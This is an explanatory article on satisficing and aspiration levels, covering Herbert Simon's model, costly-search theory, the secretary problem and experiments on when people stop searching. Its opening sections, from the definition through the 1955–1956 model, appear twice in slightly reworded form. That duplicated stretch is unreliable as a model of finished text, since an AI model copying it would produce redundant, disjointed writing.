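# Satisficing and aspiration levels in people and organizations

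## What are satisficing and aspiration levels?

A person or firm satisfices by looking for an option that meets a standard and taking it, without asking whether a better one exists. This standard, called the aspiration level, is the lowest outcome on some scale that the person or firm counts as satisfactory. Someone selling a house who will accept any offer of $15,000 or more has an aspiration level of $15,000. The usual contrast is with maximizing, which means choosing the option that scores highest on some objective.

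Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American political scientist who also worked in economics, psychology and computer science, introduced the word in 1956 as a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". He had published the model behind it a year earlier, and the idea goes back to his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. Economists, psychologists and students of organizations adopted the word, though they didn't always use it to mean the same thing. The idea also left open what happens to the standard once someone has met it. A seller who got her $15,000 may want the same amount for her next house, or she may want $20,000, or she may stop thinking in terms of "enough" and hold out for the most she can get.

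### The agent Simon wanted to replace

Economists of the early 1950s built their theories around a perfectly rational agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this agent as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the ability to solve whatever optimization problem identifies the best one. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) explained that the agent must know every alternative and know or compute the consequences of each. It must also be certain how it values those consequences, now and later, and compare them all on one scale of utility, however different they are.

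Simon's doubts began in 1934–35, when he studied public recreation in Milwaukee, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The two agency heads seemed to agree on the program's aims, yet they argued constantly over how to split the money between physical upkeep and play supervision. Simon's economics books suggested comparing what another dollar would bring in each use, but the managers couldn't do this because nobody had a measure of what a dollar spent on either produced. They also differed on what a playground was for. One saw it as a green space in a crowded city, and the other saw it as a place for children to play under adult guidance.

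Simon presented the formal model in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which proposed a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power people actually have. He later named the general approach "bounded rationality", a phrase that first appeared in 1957 according to *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024). The evidence in the 1955 paper is thin, as Simon acknowledged. He saw no sign that people perform the textbook calculations in choices of any complexity, but he based his alternative on "casual empiricism" and left it to others to find out how often people use it.

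### The 1955 and 1956 model

Simon began by simplifying *V(s)*, the value that the chooser puts on an outcome *s*. In the textbook model *V* can be any number, but in the simplest version of Simon's model it is 1 if the outcome is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't. For the house seller, $16,000 and $25,000 both score 1. An option passes only if every outcome it might lead to scores 1, so the chooser needs no probabilities. The chooser may have several goals, as in Simon's example of comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige. Each goal *i* then has its own level *kᵢ*, and an outcome is satisfactory only if *Vᵢ(s)* ≥ *kᵢ* for every *i*.

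An obvious objection is that a rational seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000. Simon had more than one reply. One is that the offers may come one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 before she hears of anything higher. Another is that the two-valued scale may be a fair approximation to a smooth curve on which extra money adds less and less value. The first reply seems to me stronger, because the second partly concedes the objection by allowing that more money is still better, though not by much.

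## What are satisficing and aspiration levels?

Satisficing means choosing an option that meets a standard, without asking whether a better one exists. The standard is called the aspiration level, and it is the lowest outcome on some scale that a person or firm counts as satisfactory. Someone selling a house who will accept any offer of $15,000 or more has an aspiration level of $15,000. The usual contrast is with maximizing, which means choosing the option that scores highest on some objective.

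Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American political scientist who also worked in economics, psychology and computer science, introduced the word "satisfice" in 1956 as a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". He had published the model behind it a year earlier, and the idea goes back to his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. Economists, psychologists and students of organizations adopted the word, but didn't always use it to mean the same thing. The idea also left open what happens to the standard once someone has met it. A seller who got her $15,000 may want the same amount for her next house, or she may want $20,000, or she may stop thinking in terms of "enough" and hold out for the most she can get.

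### The agent Simon wanted to replace

Economists of the early 1950s built their theories around a perfectly rational agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this agent as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the ability to solve whatever optimization problem picks out the best one. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) listed what this requires. The agent has to know every alternative, know or compute the consequences of each, be certain how it values those consequences now and later, and compare them all on one scale of utility, however different they are.

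Simon's doubts began in 1934–35, when he studied public recreation in Milwaukee, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The two agency heads seemed to agree on the program's aims but argued constantly over how to split the money between physical upkeep and play supervision. The answer in his economics books was to compare what another dollar would bring in each use. The managers couldn't do this because nobody had a measure of what a dollar of either produced, and because one of them saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city while the other saw it as a place for children to play under adult guidance.

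Simon published the formal model in 1955 in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, where he proposed a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power people actually have. He later named the general approach "bounded rationality". *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) dates the first use of the phrase to 1957. The 1955 paper offers little evidence, as Simon acknowledged. He saw no evidence that people perform the textbook calculations in choices of any complexity, but he based his own alternative on "casual empiricism" and did not try to establish how often people use it.

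### The 1955 and 1956 model

Simon began by simplifying *V(s)*, the value that the chooser puts on an outcome *s*. In the textbook model *V(s)* can be any number, but in the simplest version of Simon's model it is 1 if the outcome is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't. For the house seller, $16,000 and $25,000 both score 1. An option is acceptable only if every outcome it might lead to scores 1, so the chooser doesn't need probabilities. The chooser may also have several goals, as in Simon's example of comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige. Each goal *i* then has its own level *kᵢ*, and an outcome is satisfactory only if *Vᵢ(s)* ≥ *kᵢ* for every *i*.

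One objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon had two replies. First, the offers may come one at a time, so that the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 before she hears of anything higher. Second, the two-valued scale may be a fair approximation to a smooth curve on which extra money adds less and less value. The first reply is stronger, because under the second a higher price is still slightly better.

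Simon's chooser examines options in sequence and takes the first satisfactory one, so the order in which options appear can affect the choice. A chess player who finds a forced mate plays it and doesn't check whether another move also mates. Simon tested how much effort this saves on two middle-game positions, which is a very small sample. Sixteen moves, eight for each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but a search for a clearly winning line needed to examine fewer than 100.

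Finally, the aspiration level can change. Simon suggested that it rises when a person finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find. He called this "a vague principle" and took it from earlier psychological work on levels of aspiration by Kurt Lewin and others. It also served a formal purpose, because lowering the level after failure eventually makes some option acceptable, while raising it after easy success reduces the number of acceptable options. After failure, the chooser can also keep the level and consider a wider range of options, which Simon thought more persistent agents would tend to do. He also thought that upward and downward adjustments would probably differ.

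Simon's 1956 article shifted attention from the chooser to its environment. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's account. The article describes a simple organism with very limited thinking ability that survives by using a satisficing strategy suited to its environment. A standard that keeps an animal fed where food is plentiful may let it starve where food is scarce. Simon later compared the mind and its task environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, and Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, uses this image to explain why neither is enough on its own.

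### Three steps and a house hunt

Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, reduce Simon's basic model to three steps:

1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an option meets or exceeds it, and take that option.
3. If none does within a fixed period, change the level by a particular amount and go back to step 2.

After a fruitless search the change is normally downward.

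Suppose a buyer wants a house for at most $300,000 with at least 100 square meters of floor space, and gives herself a month to find one. The first house costs $330,000 and has 85 square meters, so it fails both requirements. The second costs $280,000 but has only 92 square meters. The third has 140 square meters but costs $310,000, and in this procedure extra floor space can't make up for a price above her limit. At the end of the month, she lowers her size requirement to 90 square meters and keeps her price limit the same. (Lowering her standard for price would have meant raising the limit.) The second house now meets both requirements. If it is still for sale, she buys it. Otherwise, she keeps looking and takes the first house that meets her price limit and new size requirement.

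A maximizer who could see all three houses would need to know how much money an extra square meter is worth to her. If she values it at $1,000, the third house's 48 additional square meters are worth $48,000 to her, and the house costs only $30,000 more than the second, so she buys the third. The satisficer chose without using such a value, and she may not have one.

In this version of the procedure, the level only goes down. Success ends the search, so a rise after success can show up only the next time the same person looks for a house or a job. Giarlotta and Petralia read Simon as saying that a seller may also raise her price during a search if she gets many offers just short of it, but she is then responding to promising signs before she has met her aim.

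### Four uses of one word

In the house hunt, satisficing is a stopping rule, or a rule for when to end a search. This is the core meaning of the term, and "satisficing" on its own is best used only in this sense.

Other writers use "satisficing" to mean having a two-valued utility function, with all satisfactory outcomes worth 1 and all others worth 0. Simon used such a function himself, but an agent that maximizes its expected value can behave quite differently from one that follows his rule. Suppose an investor needs $100,000 and can have either a certain $95,000 or a one-in-ten chance of $100,000 and otherwise nothing. The certain sum scores 0 and the gamble scores 0.1, so a maximizer would gamble. Under Simon's rule, she would reject both because neither guarantees her $100,000, and she would keep looking or lower her aspiration level. Artinger and colleagues trace this use of the term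 to models such as Karl Borch's of 1968, in which a decision maker maximizes an unusual objective, the probability of avoiding bankruptcy.

In its loosest sense, satisficing means any procedure that does not optimize. Artinger and colleagues could not find this meaning in Simon's early writings and date it to later, after the word had come to stand for his whole critique of economics. Simon uses both this sense and a narrower one in his Nobel lecture. He defines satisficing as ending the search at the first option that meets the aspiration level, but he also says that a manager can satisfice by finding the exact optimum of a simplified model of the firm, which involves no aspiration level.

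Psychologists also treat satisficing as a personality style. They call people who habitually settle for good enough "satisficers" and people who always seek the best "maximizers." These labels imply lasting differences between people, but the stopping rule describes a single choice, so the same person might satisfice when buying socks and maximize when choosing a surgeon.

### Aspirations, expectations and reference points

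An aspiration level is the result a person would count as satisfactory, which can differ widely from the result she expects. A student may expect a C but be satisfied only with a B or better. Aspirations and expectations are easy to confuse in data because both tend to follow past results. A firm that earned 8 percent last year may both expect and want 8 percent this year. Artinger and colleagues point out that models of how firms form aspirations closely resemble older economic models of how people form expectations.

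A reference point is the outcome against which a person judges gains and losses. It is central to prospect theory, the account of risky choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, in which a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reference point can be an aspiration level, but it can also be a person's current wealth. An investor who starts with $100,000, wants $110,000 and ends up with $105,000 has gained relative to her starting wealth but fallen short of her aspiration. Under prospect theory, she also has no reason to stop at her reference point, because each extra dollar above it still adds value, though less than the one before.

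### Risk and uncertainty

Whether satisficing is sensible depends on what the chooser can know. Under risk, she knows all the options, all the possible outcomes and the probability of each, as in a lottery with printed odds. Under uncertainty, she cannot list everything that might happen. The statistician Leonard Savage, who set out the modern theory of expected utility in 1954, gave planning a picnic as an example of uncertainty and said his theory did not apply to it.

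Artinger and colleagues base their survey on this distinction and place two further cases between its two extremes. In the first, which they call ambiguity, the chooser knows every possible outcome but not their probabilities. (Many economists call this "uncertainty", which causes some confusion.) In the second, the problem is intractable. It is well defined, as in chess, but there are too many possibilities for a person or computer to find the best one.

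They conclude that under risk, optimization sets the benchmark and satisficing typically does worse, while under uncertainty or intractability, a simple rule with an aspiration level can match or beat much more complex methods. They add that even under risk, the optimal policy is often a threshold too when search is costly. Simon worked one out for a house seller in an appendix to his 1955 paper. Under uncertainty or intractability, nobody can calculate the best answer, so researchers have to compare strategies on cases not used to fit either one, and the result holds for the kinds of cases they tested.

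The distinction between known odds and uncertainty also affects how long a person might keep a limited aim. Someone who knows all the odds could, with enough effort, drop her standard and compute the best option. Under uncertainty there is no best option to compute, though she can still go on wanting more.

### What can become of a limited aim

A limited aim is one that a person or firm can fully meet, after which they stop seeking more. For example, a freelance designer wants $4,000 a month and takes on no more work once she has earned it. One month she gets a generous client and earns $6,000. Three things can then happen to her aim.

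The aspiration level may stay the same. The next month she stops at $4,000 again, even with more work on offer. A stopping point that doesn't change after good results is evidence that the level hasn't moved.

A person's aspiration level may rise with her earnings. For example, she may now work until she has earned $5,000 in a month, and be disappointed by an amount that would have satisfied her in the spring. She still stops when she reaches her target, but the target depends on what she has earned before.

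Or she may switch to maximizing. She then has no target figure in mind and takes every job that pays more than her time is worth to her. She will still stop working at some point, so stopping alone doesn't show whether she is satisficing or maximizing. When she maximizes, her stopping point depends on the fees on offer and the value of her free time, and last month's total doesn't by itself affect it.

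Her bank statements alone would rarely show whether she was satisficing or maximizing. Earnings that climb from $4,000 to $5,000 to $6,000 fit a rising aspiration level and a maximizer in a growing market equally well. Artinger and colleagues therefore want evidence on the process: what people looked at, in what order, and when they stopped. Even that may not be enough over a long period. Simon allowed that in long-run equilibrium, an aspiration level that keeps adapting might lead to the same choices as maximizing with search costs included.

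The generous client may also have taught the designer that her work fetches more than she thought, in which case she would be raising her target in response to new information. A cleaner test would check whether her target rises even after a success that carries no information about the future, such as a stroke of luck. If her target drops to $3,000 after a lean spell and returns to $4,000 when work picks up, it has followed her experience without growing. To show that success raises aims over time, a researcher has to compare the size of the rises with the size of the falls.

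## Is satisficing just maximizing with the costs of search included?

Someone who stops at the first good-enough offer may still be maximizing. If finding each further offer takes time or money, holding out for the highest price can lose more than it gains, and the best policy is often to set a threshold and take the first offer that reaches it. An observer couldn't distinguish this from satisficing. In *Bounding rationality to the world*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) describe a common doctrine that bounded rationality is merely optimization with search costs included. They reject it, as Simon did. The doctrine works well when the searcher knows how likely better offers are, but much less well when she doesn't, and it can't explain why someone would want no more than a certain amount.

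### When is one more offer worth its cost?

Suppose buyers for a house turn up one at a time, and each offer costs the seller *c* in advertising and lost time. The offers are independent, and she can wait for as many as she likes. She knows the distribution *F*, where *F(x)* is the probability that an offer is *x* or less.

Say her best offer so far is *r*. Another offer gains her nothing if it is below *r*, and gains her *x* − *r* if it is some higher amount *x*. Her expected gain from one more draw is therefore the average of *x* − *r* over all offers above *r*, weighted by their probabilities. The gain shrinks as *r* rises, because fewer offers beat a high *r* and they beat it by less. So there is a single value of *r* at which the gain exactly equals the cost:

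*c* = ∫ (*x* − *r*) d*F(x)*, taken over all *x* above *r*.

This is the reservation value. She should sell if she is offered *r* or more and otherwise keep looking. Refusing an offer doesn't change *r*, because the next offer has the same odds and the same search cost as the last one.

If offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the integral is (1 − *r*)²/2, which gives *r* = 1 − √(2*c*) for any cost up to 0.5. She accepts each offer with probability 1 − *r*, so she needs 1/(1 − *r*) offers on average. The dollar figures below are for a house that attracts offers between $10,000 and $20,000.

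| Cost per offer | Reservation value | Average number of offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 ($200) | 0.8 ($18,000) | 5 |
| 0.005 ($50) | 0.9 ($19,000) | 10 |
| 0.00005 (50 cents) | 0.99 ($19,900) | 100 |

The reservation value also equals the amount she can expect to keep after paying for the search. At $200 per offer, she sells for $19,000 on average, halfway between her reservation value and the top of the range. She sees an average of five offers, which cost $1,000, so she keeps $18,000.

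Each time the search cost falls to a quarter of its previous level, the gap between the seller's threshold and the highest possible price halves, so the threshold approaches the maximum as the cost approaches zero. A standard that exists only because search is costly therefore doesn't permanently limit what someone wants. The seller who settled for $18,000 always wanted as much as she could get, and she would hold out for more if advertising were cheaper.

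### Deadlines, prices and boxes

In Simon's own version of the problem, from the appendix to the 1955 paper, the seller sets an acceptance price each day. The best price for today is the amount she would expect to get if she didn't sell today and set her prices optimally from tomorrow on. If there is a last day, on which she will take a price she is sure of getting, she can find the best price for each earlier day by working backward from it.

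When a search has a deadline, the threshold for accepting an offer falls over time. *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (Ferguson, 1989), a history of such puzzles, describes Moser's 1956 solution for offers spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no search cost and no returning to a refused offer. The seller should refuse anything below about 0.70 with three offers still to come, 0.625 with two, and 0.5 with one. A maximizer with a deadline therefore also lowers its standard after a fruitless search, which is the last step of Simon's procedure.

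The economics of costly search is usually traced to George Stigler's *The Economics of Information* (1961). Stigler observed that Chicago dealers quoted prices from $2,350 to $2,515 for the same model of Chevrolet, so buyers could save money by comparing. In his simplest example, half the sellers of a good ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who visits one seller expects to pay $2.50. Visiting two lowers the expected best price to $2.25, and visiting three lowers it to $2.125. She should stop when another visit would cost more than it is expected to save, so if each visit costs 10 cents, she should visit three sellers.

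But a buyer who hears $2 at the first shop has no reason to visit two more. She does better to stop at the first shop that asks $2, which takes two visits on average if there are plenty of sellers. Her expected total cost is then $2.20, including visits, compared with $2.425 for a fixed three visits. *Economics of Information and Job Search* (McCall, 1970) applied such a threshold to unemployed workers and derived the equation for *r* given above. Statisticians had solved the same problem for house sellers about ten years before. McCall also used the threshold to explain why some people stop looking for work. Searching isn't worthwhile for someone whose income and leisure without a job are worth more than the reservation value.

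All of this assumes that every draw comes from the same distribution. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, let the options differ. Pandora faces closed boxes, each with its own opening cost, waiting time and distribution of rewards, and she can keep only one reward. He proved that she should work out a reservation value for each box separately, open the boxes in descending order of reservation value, and stop once her best reward so far exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

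It can be best to search first an option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At 10 percent interest per period, alpha on its own is worth 55.5 and omega only 19.7. Yet the company should try omega first, for an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 if it starts with alpha. The reservation values, about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha, give the same order. If omega succeeds, the company avoids the cost of alpha, whereas even a good result from alpha is modest.

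We can infer little about a searcher's ambition from where it stops. *Sequential Search with Planning* (Sonal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer example, in which two oil firms are deciding whether to go on to a further stage of exploration. The next stage costs 10 and yields 100 with probability one half, so its reservation value is 100 − 10/0.5 = 80. The first firm has already paid for access to that stage. The second would have to pay another 10 for access, which lowers its reservation value to 60. If both have found reserves worth 70, the first continues and the second stops, even though they want the same thing.

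### A threshold for finding the very best

In the secretary problem, an employer sees a known number of applicants in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. She can rank the people she has seen so far but knows nothing else about their quality. She succeeds only if she hires the best of the whole group.

Her best rule is to reject an opening batch of applicants and then hire the first person who is better than everyone before them. Suppose the pool is large, the batch is the first fraction *x* of it, and the best applicant comes a fraction *t* of the way through, after the batch. The employer reaches that applicant only if the best of the earlier applicants was in the batch, because otherwise she would already have hired someone. The probability of this is *x*/*t*. Adding up over all positions from *x* to 1 gives a success rate of −*x* ln *x*, which reaches its maximum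 of 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, when *x* is also 1/*e*.

So she uses 37 percent of the applicants to set a standard and takes the first later applicant who exceeds it. She searches as a satisficer would, but with the most demanding aim possible, and she fails 63 percent of the time. If she can see each applicant's score and knows the distribution the scores come from, her chance of success in a large pool rises to 58 percent. *Bounds in Secretary Problems* puts her chance at 43.5 percent in an intermediate case, where the scores are spread evenly over a range whose width she knows but whose location she doesn't.

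Ferguson applies the problem, not very seriously, to the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who spent almost two years considering eleven women after his first wife died and married the fifth. With eleven candidates, the optimal rule is to pass over the first four and take the next one who is better than all of them. Marrying the fifth fits this rule, but Kepler interviewed all eleven and, on the advice of friends, went back and proposed to the fourth, who turned him down. He may have wanted a good rank on average, weighed the time and effort of each interview, or cared about something other than rank. Even with a long letter from Kepler explaining his reasons, Ferguson can't tell which problem Kepler was solving.

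### What the searcher would have to know

To compute *r*, the seller needs to know *F* and *c*. Simon pointed out that his own formula required "virtually complete information" about future offers, and he argued that people don't generally know what it costs to discover more options. Stigler conceded that a buyer in a completely new market has no idea how much search is rational. Todd and Gigerenzer argue that adding search costs can make the theory more demanding than perfect rationality, because the agent also has to foresee what more information would bring, what it would cost, and what she would give up while looking for it.

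Suppose the seller who pays $200 per offer believes that offers run up to $20,000, but they actually stop at $19,000. She holds out for $18,000 and expects to need five offers. Only one offer in nine is high enough, so she needs nine on average. After costs she clears $16,700, about $400 less than she would with the correct threshold of roughly $17,100. A loss this small gives some support to the view that people behave roughly as if they had done the calculation. But if offers stop below $18,000 and she never revises her beliefs, she never sells.

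The seller can learn about the market as offers come in, and McCall sketched how she might update her estimate after each one. But once she is learning, her best rule is usually no longer a simple threshold. Lehrer and Li (2026), in *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations*, trace this to two effects of an offer. A high offer gives the seller something better to fall back on, which is a reason to stop, but it can also convince her that the market is stronger than she thought, which is a reason to go on. She might accept $18,000 from a buyer whose offer of $19,500 she would have refused in the hope of much more.

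Lehrer and Li prove that a simple cutoff can become optimal again if the searcher learns less. When an offer fails to beat her best so far, she finds out only that it failed, not by how much. Her beliefs then change less, and under fairly mild conditions the pull toward stopping always outweighs the pull toward continuing. Learning less simplifies the optimal rule but doesn't make her better off.

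Simon suggested that a seller who lacks the information start with a high price, watch the offers, and move the price up or down until an offer is acceptable, without calculating any probabilities. Finding out whether this brings her close to *r* requires experiments on how people search, because it can't be derived mathematically.

### Deciding how much to decide

Thinking is costly too, and counting that cost leads to a regress, which Conlisk describes in the 1996 survey *Why Bounded Rationality?* If the original problem is which pension plan to choose, the next is how much effort to put into choosing, given that effort is costly. Solving that second problem also takes effort, which raises a third problem of how much effort to put into deciding how much effort to put in, and so on without end. Conlisk quotes the economist Leif Johansen's conclusion that "at some point a decision must be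 taken on intuitive grounds."

One might stop at *F(P)*, where the decision maker chooses an amount of deliberation *T*, at a cost of *C* per unit, to maximize the expected payoff of the resulting decision minus *CT*. The economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt called the result an "optimally imperfect decision". Conlisk asks why somebody who can't solve *P* should be able to solve *F(P)*, which is often harder. The decision maker might learn the right amount of deliberation by trial and error, but only over a long run of problems that all call for the same amount and never become easy. A buyer for a supermarket chain may face such a run, but most people choose a pension plan only a few times in their lives.

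*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) reviews attempts to end the regress mathematically. Some theorists show that the series of problems converges to a limit, typically after uncountably many steps, and others show that beyond some level, further deliberation always leads to the same action. Thorstad objects that real people with limited abilities don't face anything like these problems. He instead judges an action separately from the deliberation that led to it. For example, a traveler who wants a hotel within five miles of a conference may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and end up paying nearly $150 for a mediocre one. She booked a worse room than she could have, but satisficing may still have been a sensible way to search.

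Conlisk advises modeling *P* and *F(P)* and ignoring the rest, which seems reasonable for economists who want to predict behavior. But economists who do this give up the claim that satisficing is optimization at every level. At some level the person has to use a rule she didn't arrive at by optimizing, and "stop when it's good enough" is an obvious candidate.

### When a cruder rule predicts better

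So far the simple rule has been a way to save effort at some loss of quality, but under uncertainty it can also give better results. When someone fits a model to past data and uses it on new cases, the expected squared error comes from bias, variance, and noise that no model can remove. Bias is the error that would remain on average over many samples because the model has the wrong shape. Variance arises because the estimates change by chance from sample to sample. A flexible model has low bias but may have high variance, since it fits the accidents of the sample along with the pattern. A crude rule usually has high bias and low variance.

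Suppose the house seller knows that offers spread over a $10,000 range but not where the range lies. To estimate the average offer, she could use last year's average price, which happens to be $1,000 off. Or she could average some recent offers to her neighbors, which has no bias but depends on which offers she hears about. With four offers, the typical error of that average is about $1,440, so last year's price is more accurate. With nine offers the error is about $960, and the two methods are nearly equal. With 25 it is about $580, and last year's price is clearly worse. Any error in the average shifts her reservation value by the same amount.

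Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim found something similar with real customers in *Instant Customer Base Analysis* (2008). Retail managers often treat customers as inactive if they have bought nothing for a fixed period, such as nine months. The study compared this threshold with a standard statistical model that estimates each customer's purchase and dropout rates. The threshold classified 83 percent of an apparel retailer's customers correctly, compared with 75 percent for the model. For an airline, the threshold was right 77 percent of the time and the model 74 percent, and for an online CD seller both were right 77 percent of the time. These results support simple thresholds in general more than satisficing, because a cutoff for inactive customers isn't an aspiration level.

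The advantage shrinks as data grow, because more observations reduce variance but not bias, though it can shrink very slowly. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared splitting money equally among all available assets with 14 methods that estimate the best portfolio from past returns. None of the 14 was consistently better across seven data sets. They calculated that the standard optimizing method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. These figures assume that the market stays the same throughout.

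These results are evidence against the idea that satisficing is always a low-effort approximation to a better calculation, but they don't show that it is the best choice in general. A crude rule does better than a more complex calculation when its bias is small for the problem at hand, and nobody can be sure of that without testing the rule on new cases.

### Is the threshold a means or an end?

One seller may accept the first offer of at least $18,000 because getting more offers costs too much. Another may do so because $18,000 pays off her debts and she has no use for more. Artinger and colleagues point out that Simon's two-valued scale can represent either case.

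The two sellers behave alike until something changes. If search becomes nearly free, the seller with costly offers raises her threshold toward $20,000, and the seller with debts still stops at $18,000. If two buyers arrive together, one offering $18,500 and the other $19,500, the first seller takes the higher offer. The second has no reason to prefer either. (A real person would probably take the extra $1,000, which suggests that purely final thresholds are rare for money, or at least that the threshold is seldom the only thing people care about.)

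The derivation of *r* covers only the seller for whom the threshold is a means, because it assumes an agent who values every extra dollar, less the cost of finding it. The same mathematics can represent the other seller's wants if prices of $18,000 or more score 1 and lower prices score 0. One offer in five is then good enough, so searching is worthwhile as long as the cost of an offer is below 0.2 on that scale, and she stops at $18,000 however low that cost falls. But the theorist has assumed the $18,000 from the start, and the calculation doesn't show why she wants that amount or whether she will want $20,000 for her next house.

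## Do people stop searching when they find something good enough?

In experiments that follow a search from start to finish, most people stop roughly when a threshold rule predicts they will. But the threshold is imprecise, and it shifts with the number of options, the effort of checking each one and the number of chances left.

### What a final choice leaves out

If nobody knows the order in which people searched, satisficing can explain any pattern of final choices. Suppose a shopper picks the jam she would rank fourth out of the ten on a shelf. She may have stopped at the first jar that was good enough, or she may have looked at all ten and misjudged them. If she picks a different jar from the same shelf next week, she may have looked at the jars in a different order. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, point out that choosing one option over another may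 reveal a preference, or only that the chooser didn't know about the other option. Any series of choices fits satisficing if we assume that every jar was good enough and the shopper always took the first one she saw.

Some researchers assume the order in which people consider options instead of observing it. In *A simple satisficing model*, Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022) describe an earlier study in which two of them looked for satisficing in an ordinary survey. They assumed that people read the options from left to right, tried 944 possible satisficing rules, and found that only a minority of respondents chose according to one. That result depends on the assumed reading order.

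Researchers can test whether a shopper satisfices if they record the order in which she looks at options. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, lists two predictions. Unless she has looked at everything, she should choose the last option she looked at, and the value of the best option she has seen so far should predict whether she keeps looking. It also helps to know which option she would take at each moment if she had to decide immediately.

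### Sums on a screen

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, found a way to record that provisional choice. Their options were amounts of money, written out in words as strings of additions and subtractions. Each string had three or seven operations, and students at New York University saw 10, 20 or 40 options at a time. The average value was about $4 and the maximum was $35. The students saw a graph of the distribution beforehand, so they didn't need to search to learn what values to expect.

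In the ordinary version of the task, 22 students had no time limit and still missed the best option in almost 38 percent of rounds. Another 76 students had two minutes per round and could change their selection at any time. The computer then picked a random moment, and the student's selection at that moment became her choice for the round. A student who had found $9 therefore had a reason to keep it selected while she continued looking.

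If students work out one sum at a time and keep the best, each new selection should be worth more than the last. For almost 70 percent of students, more than 90 percent of switches fitted this pattern. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the dollar value that best separated stopping from continuing to search, using data from the 68 students whose switches fitted the pattern clearly better than random clicking would.

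| Options on screen | Threshold, short sums | Threshold, long sums | Missed the best, short sums | Missed the best, long sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 | 11% | 47% |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 | 26% | 59% |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 | 38% | 81% |

These thresholds correctly classified between 78 and 90 percent of the decisions to stop or continue, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The estimates assume that everyone in a given condition has the same threshold, apart from random variation, and they fit a few students very badly.

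Two other explanations fit the data less well. One was that students searched for a fixed time and then took their best find, but those who found a high value at once stopped quickly, and those who switched most often took much longer. The other was that students checked every sum but made arithmetic mistakes. To fit the choices, the mistakes had to be huge compared with the $4 average, and the fitted model still predicted that students would miss the best of 40 long sums 44 percent of the time, when they actually missed it 81 percent. Mistakes that large would also have made students switch to worse options much more often than they did.

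These students could be satisficing in Simon's sense, or maximizing with the effort of search included. The lower thresholds for long sums fit both explanations, since harder sums take more effort. But a maximizer's reservation value doesn't depend on how many options remain, so the threshold should be the same for 10 sums as for 40. In the ordinary task, the threshold for short sums was about $10 with 10 options and $16 with 40. For both thresholds to be optimal, checking a sum would have to take about five times as much effort with 10 options as with 40, although the sums were equally hard.

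A second reason for doubt is that Caplin and colleagues found no sign that the students' thresholds fell during the two minutes. A maximizer's threshold should fall, because the payment moment was random and further search became less and less likely to affect the payment as time passed. The researchers suggest that the students used a rule of thumb from everyday life, where people don't know what is on offer and a bigger selection is worth exploring for longer.

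The order of search mattered too, as Simon's model implies. About half of the 76 students worked down the screen from the top, and these students were less likely to find the best sum when it was near the bottom.

### Noodles and snacks

Most products differ in several ways, unlike sums, which have a single correct ranking. Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe (2012), in *A Satisficing Choice Model*, used eye tracking to follow people as they chose among pictures of instant noodles. Their model uses Simon's rule for several goals, so a low price can't make up for a disliked flavor. The data strongly supported the stopping rule, and the model predicted held-out choices better than a standard logit model, in which good attributes offset bad ones. But the logit model is a fairly weak comparison, because it also assumes that shoppers consider every product. A model in which shoppers pick the best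 of the products they have looked at would be harder to beat.

Some people kept looking after they had found a satisfactory product. According to Sandorf and colleagues, Stüttgen and his coauthors thought these shoppers may have been confirming that they had chosen well. Their behavior contradicts Dean's first prediction because they didn't choose the last product they looked at, but they may still have bought the product because it met their standard.

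The clearest evidence against a strict threshold comes from *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011). The researchers asked 41 Caltech students to fast for three hours and then rate 70 snacks from −5 to 5. The students then had three seconds to choose from each set of 4, 9 or 16 snacks, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. At the end, one round was drawn at random, and students could eat the snack they had chosen in it or lost $3 if they hadn't chosen in time.

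If the students used a strict threshold, their chance of ending the search should jump from zero to 100 percent at some rating. Instead it climbed gradually with the rating of the snack the student was looking at and never passed 50 percent, even when the researchers counted only the first two seconds. The students also didn't simply look at as many snacks as they could before the deadline, because their chance of stopping rose gradually with the number they had seen. Reutskaja and colleagues got the best fit from a hybrid model in which the chance of stopping rises with both elapsed time and the value of the best snack so far.

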